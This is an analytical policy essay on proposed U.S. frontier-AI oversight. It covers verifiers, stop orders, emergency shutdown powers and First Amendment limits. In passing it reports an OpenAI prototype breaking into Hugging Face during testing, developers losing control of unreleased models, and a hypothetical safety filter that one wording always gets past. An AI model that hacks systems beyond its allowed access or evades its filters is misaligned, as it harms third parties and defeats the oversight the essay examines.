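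The tests are unusually specific. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company needs at least 500 questions its model should refuse and another 500 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second. The standard limits both failures to refuse and unnecessary refusals, which neither SB 53 nor the American order does. Products built on a model that has already passed go through a simpler local registration, much like ControlAI's automatic approvals.

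This shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services and still have a competitive industry. It is poor evidence about catastrophic risk, because the system exists largely to control models' output. The standard's list of dangers begins with content that undermines state power or "core socialist values". A model could pass without anyone checking whether it can hack into a power station. The rules also do not cover models that a company uses only in-house, or weights that it publishes for users abroad. For American critics of licensing, the system mainly confirms that officials with the power to block dangerous chatbots can also block them on political grounds.

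### Which would survive in court?

The First Amendment limits both disclosure and approval requirements in the United States. Disclosure looks legally safer, because since 1985 the Supreme Court has let governments require sellers to state "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services. That probably covers a model's release date and test scores, but it may not cover a developer's view of how likely its product is to cause a catastrophe.

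Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California show the danger. One blocked parts of a law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. The other blocked a requirement that online services assess and report whether they might expose children to harmful content. In both cases the court thought the state was probably forcing companies to give opinions on contested subjects. SB 53 also requires companies to make judgments, but these are about the dangers of their own products, which makes them closer to ordinary safety warnings. No court appears to have ruled on this yet.

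Licensing raises the older fear of a censor who reads everything before publication, which is why Castro compares AI models to publishing and speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think licensing could survive a First Amendment challenge. They expect courts to protect the algorithms that researchers write and discuss, and probably the text that people produce with a model, but not the weights, which are machine instructions that no human can read. Even if the First Amendment does apply, courts accept some licensing schemes that affect speech, provided they include clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a duty on the government to justify a refusal.

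A scheme that ignores what the speech is about may not need all of these. Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous AI, hope that safety tests would count as neutral because they are aimed at conduct such as hacking. But a test for bioweapon instructions has to look at the content of the answers, and the government would then have to show a compelling reason and a narrow rule. Mark and Scher take some comfort from a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. The Court has never decided whether software or a model's output is speech.

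The June 12 letter did badly on the first of the four safeguards because the government had published no standard that Anthropic could have met. A well-drafted statute would do better, but it might differ from modern drug law, which lets the FDA wait for a company to prove its case. If courts treated models as speech, officials would have to decide quickly and defend any refusal themselves. Congress might then find it safer to copy the drug law of 1938, under which a company could go ahead unless the government objected in time.

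## Can government stop dangerous releases without approving every one?

Most of the AI safety bills that members of Congress drafted in 2026 would let developers release models without permission, but would give someone a way to intervene if a model looked dangerous. The bills differ mainly in how much officials would have to judge safety themselves. The lightest design would have an official check only that a safety report was complete, while the heaviest would let an official block a model or stop a company from training it.

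### A pause before release

AI disclosure laws could copy two parts of the 1933 Act that they now leave out, the waiting period and the stop order. Tarn, the imaginary developer with the 99 percent filter, would then have to publish its transparency report 20 days before releasing its model. Officials could ask who wrote the harmful requests and whether any of them were in the filter's training data. If they were, officials might catch the mistake before anyone could use the model. If Tarn refused to correct it, the agency could suspend the release, and Tarn could challenge the suspension in court. Under the 1933 Act, a company has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review a stop order.

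The pause would help most with models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the weights after release. It would also require little of officials, who need to know much less to spot a missing test than to decide whether a model is safe.

But Tarn could tell the truth and release the model anyway. If it reported that one wording gets past the filter every time, the agency would have no grounds for an order, just as the SEC cannot stop Calder from selling shares once Calder admits that it may fail. The pause would also do nothing about a model that its developer never releases, like the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face.

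### Merit review by a private body

The FRONTIER Act would add a safety judgment for the biggest companies, made by private bodies. Under the July text in the U.S. House, a developer is "very large" if over three years it has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Such a developer would have to hire a licensed verifier and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models the developer uses only in-house. Tarn, with revenue of $700 million a year, is far too small to need a verifier.

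At least every six months, the verifier would report on whether the developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as safeguards good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. This is effectively merit review, because the verifier has to decide whether the model is worth its dangers, and a truthful report is not enough to pass.

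Suppose Tarn grows large enough to need a verifier, and its new model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits. The verifier puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 100, which is an expected loss of $10 billion, so the model passes. An equally competent verifier might put the chance at 3 in 100. The expected loss would then be $30 billion, and the model would fail. Nobody has the data to tell which estimate is right. Hilke found that state officials could hardly tell good stocks from bad, even though they had company accounts to study.

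The definition also lets a developer skip cheap precautions. If Tarn could cut the expected loss from $10 billion to $1 billion with a $1 billion filter, the model would still pass without the filter. People who gain nothing from the model would remain exposed to a danger Tarn could have reduced.

The Commerce Department would mostly judge the verifiers rather than the models. To get a licence, a verifier would propose its own tests and methods, and a new Under Secretary for AI Security would have to find every part of the plan adequate. Fathom, a group that backs independent verification, welcomes the prospect of a competitive market for it. Competition could produce better tests than a small government office would devise, but it could also produce easier ones, because developers would choose which verifier to hire.

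An unfavorable report from the verifier would have limited effect under the July bill. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done or planned to do in response, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that was enough. The developer would also have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It could owe up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, withholding access or missing these deadlines, but the bill sets no penalty for rejecting the verifier's advice.

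A developer would not have to wait for a verifier's report before releasing a model. If a verifier reports on January 10 and the developer releases a new model on February 1, the next regular report may not be due until July 10. But the verifier would have to report within seven days if it decided that its earlier approval no longer held, and the Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time.

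Verification would also start slowly. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. Even if the department licensed a verifier that day, existing developers would have until August 2028 to hire one. The bill also lets officials raise the 10^26 computing threshold but not lower it, even if smaller training runs become dangerous.

### Who pays the verifier?

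Auditors and credit rating agencies have long taken fees from the companies they judge. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. Banks that put together mortgage securities paid Moody's to rate them. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the federal commission that investigated the financial crisis.

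A verifier would face the same temptation. Suppose it earns $20 million a year from Tarn and expects a harsh report to carry a 25 percent chance of losing the contract. Its expected loss from a harsh report is $5 million. Suppose a lenient report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a disaster that destroys the verifier's business, which is worth $200 million. Its expected loss from a lenient report is only $200,000. Many verifiers would be honest anyway, but they would expect to lose 25 times as much money by being harsh as by being lenient.

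In 1933 Congress tried to correct this imbalance by letting buyers sue auditors and underwriters. The FRONTIER Act would instead restrict lawsuits against licensed verifiers. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only if its wilful misconduct had killed or seriously injured someone, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. A hospital that lost only money could not sue, even if the verifier had been dishonest.

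The drafters may have feared that nobody would take the job otherwise, and that worry has some precedent. In 2010 Congress exposed rating agencies to Section 11 lawsuits over ratings in registration statements. The agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings, sales of new asset-backed bonds stalled, and within days the SEC's staff allowed issuers to leave the ratings out.

Lawsuits might not change the verifier's incentives much, because a business worth $200 million cannot lose more than that. Changing who hires the verifier would matter more. If the government chose the verifier and Tarn could not dismiss it, the verifier would lose no money by writing a harsh report, and even a small fear of losing its licence would give it a reason to be honest.

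An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this. Factories there had to hire their own environmental auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three colleagues changed the system for a random half of the factories. Auditors were assigned at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the changes were made together, the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Repeating measurements would also be much harder for AI releases, because the chance of a catastrophe is harder to measure than smoke.

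*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes something similar for AI. Developers' fees would pass through a fund that the regulator runs. No verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and verifiers would rotate. In a mature system, each developer would have two verifiers for every type of risk, one that it chose and one that the government assigned. If their findings differed markedly, the regulator would investigate, which could expose a lenient verifier before a disaster. ARI would also remove verifiers' protection from lawsuits once the system relied on their work.

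The July FRONTIER Act has milder remedies. It would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and would leave the detailed rules on conflicts of interest to the Commerce Department. It would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on whether verifiers remain independent. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* takes this yearly report as a sign that the drafters remembered the lessons of finance, but the report would not change who hires the verifier.

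The bill's strongest sanction could also lead verifiers to protect themselves by recommending every repair they can think of, much as a company's lawyers fill a prospectus with warnings. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate repair.

Another reported idea is an industry body under the SEC. Brokers already have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for its members and punishes those who break them. The SEC approves most of these rules, and punished brokers can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 1934, Douglas wanted supervised industry bodies to control new securities, and Congress later created the legal basis for the brokers' body while he was chairman of the SEC. An AI version could draw on the developers' experts, but it would depend on the developers'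 fees, and a handful of companies could dominate it much more easily than thousands of brokers can dominate theirs.

### Government examiners and corrective orders

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, announced revisions on November 19 that would address two weaknesses of the July version. The government could issue corrective orders, so a developer could no longer ignore a bad assessment without consequences. It would also assign evaluators, which would stop developers from choosing lenient ones.

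A corrective order would suit many faults better than a shutdown. If an evaluator found a wording that always got past Tarn's filter, an official could order Tarn to repair the filter by a certain date while customers kept using the model. The effect of such orders would depend largely on how serious a fault had to be to justify one and whether an appeal would suspend it. Trahan's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, included a summary, with the full text to follow.

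ARI would have officials do more of the judging from the start because no healthy market in verifiers exists yet. The government would set minimum standards for every framework and could not later accept a lower level of safety. Its examiners would work like the Federal Reserve teams that permanently supervise the largest banks. Private verifiers might eventually help check whether developers follow their frameworks, but the government would always decide whether the frameworks were good enough.

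Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how much AI was automating their research, including measures an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work. They would have four business days to report a material change. Officials, as well as METR, might then have seen Anthropic's private estimate that its research was moving almost twice as fast.

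ARI's plan comes close to requiring approval for every release. Each framework would have to state when the developer must stop, and the developer would have to halt further work or deployment during any dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate. An examiner who was slow to settle them could hold up a release almost as effectively as a licensing office. The examiners would also need far more money than CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has now.

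Three House members released an outline of a similar but less detailed bill, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day as Trahan's revisions. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, described required safety frameworks, civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, said that companies should be able to show they have done their homework before their systems go into wide use, and that outsiders would check it. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

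### Stopping a model in an emergency

Several proposals would let developers release models freely but give the government power to shut one down. The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed version. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the training, in-house use or release of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and anyone who disobeyed could owe $10 million a day.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment, that lasts up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing before the department, which would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding. Until a final order replaced the provisional one, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. They could overturn a final order only if it was unlawful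 or arbitrary.

The government kept Claude Fable 5 off the market for 18 days in June. Under the FRONTIER Act, a shutdown of that length could begin and end before any court reviewed the reasons for it. Under ARI's version, emergency orders would instead lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them, and the government would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was already happening or about to happen.

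A confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would go further to protect developers. According to The Next Web's account of the text, which Politico published in October, the government could block a model only after showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. The government might not have met that standard for blocking Fable 5, since Anthropic found that eight other models could do the same task. But going to court first takes time, and OpenAI's models finished their attack on Hugging Face in four days.

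| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | When | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop order on the 1933 model | An agency | The report is false or incomplete | Before or after release | Review the order if the developer appeals |
| FRONTIER Act verifiers, July version | A private verifier, which can only advise | The developer's records, staff and systems | At least every six months | None, since the verifier gives no orders |
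| FRONTIER Act emergency orders | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Before or after release | Review final orders only |
| ARI's emergency orders | Named senior officials | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | Before or after release | Must extend any order that lasts beyond 72 hours |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Only once the court agrees | Must rule first |
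| Senate draft | The government | A judgment that the model is unsafe | Before release | Hear the developer's challenge |

The July "kill switch" bill that Baeza Garcia reported would give shutdown powers to the Department of Homeland Security. The department includes the agency that helps hospitals and power companies defend their computers, so it may hear about attacks early, but it has less experience testing AI models than the Commerce Department.

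The FRONTIER Act would also limit the government. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This could prevent some improvised bans, but an official might get around the limit by citing another reason, such as export control.

The emergency power might not have helped in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI might have had to report the June alert as a loss of control, but the Secretary could have stopped the test only if it threatened what the bill defines as a catastrophe. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes this gap in a heading: "We can see a lot, but still only act on large events." Trahan's corrective orders might cover smaller events, depending on the orders' final wording.

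Emergency powers also come too late for weights that people have already downloaded. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly working with them, but not an unrelated person who has a copy on a private computer.

### Blocking a release or a training run

A draft Senate bill would let the government act before an emergency by blocking certain models that it judged unsafe. The developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarized a Reuters report on the talks between John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a senior Democrat. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on the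 tests.

Like the drug law of 1938, this would let products reach the market unless officials objected. That is an advantage for many ordinary models, but a dangerous model could be released because nobody had read its file.

The draft would also give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. If courts interpret this duty as they do ordinary negligence, Tarn would have to add the $1 billion filter that it can skip under the FRONTIER Act's definition. Under a duty of care, however, courts judge whether a model is safe, usually after someone is hurt.

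In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports and other groups asked for binding government safety standards and independent audits of every advanced model. They argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding rules, because companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

Dario Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, focuses on what happens before release. Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If each new generation takes six months, and the developer could do nothing useful during the wait, the cycle would become a third to a half longer.

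That pause would give evaluators time to study a model at the stage when the OpenAI prototype did its damage. Amodei opposes a general halt to development. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Anthropic could handle the extra staffing and delays more easily than a new competitor, but the wait would also slow Anthropic's own research.

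### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act began with three sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Two months later, Trahan was still revising the FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act was still an outline. The Senate negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and Cruz had already cancelled one committee session on AI.

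The proposals also differ on state laws. The July FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers over transparency, auditing and incident reports. If "new" covers laws that already exist, California could lose the power to enforce its framework rules as soon as the bill passed, up to a year before the federal rules took effect. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized this part of the bill and its lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The Senate draft would override state AI laws too. Anthropic's bill would override some of them, though the company said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. ARI and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act would let states set stricter rules.

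Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then take over the majority, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026), published after the November elections. House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies and propose new rules in response to hacks that models carried out during testing, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). Republicans complained that the federal government was not enforcing existing laws.
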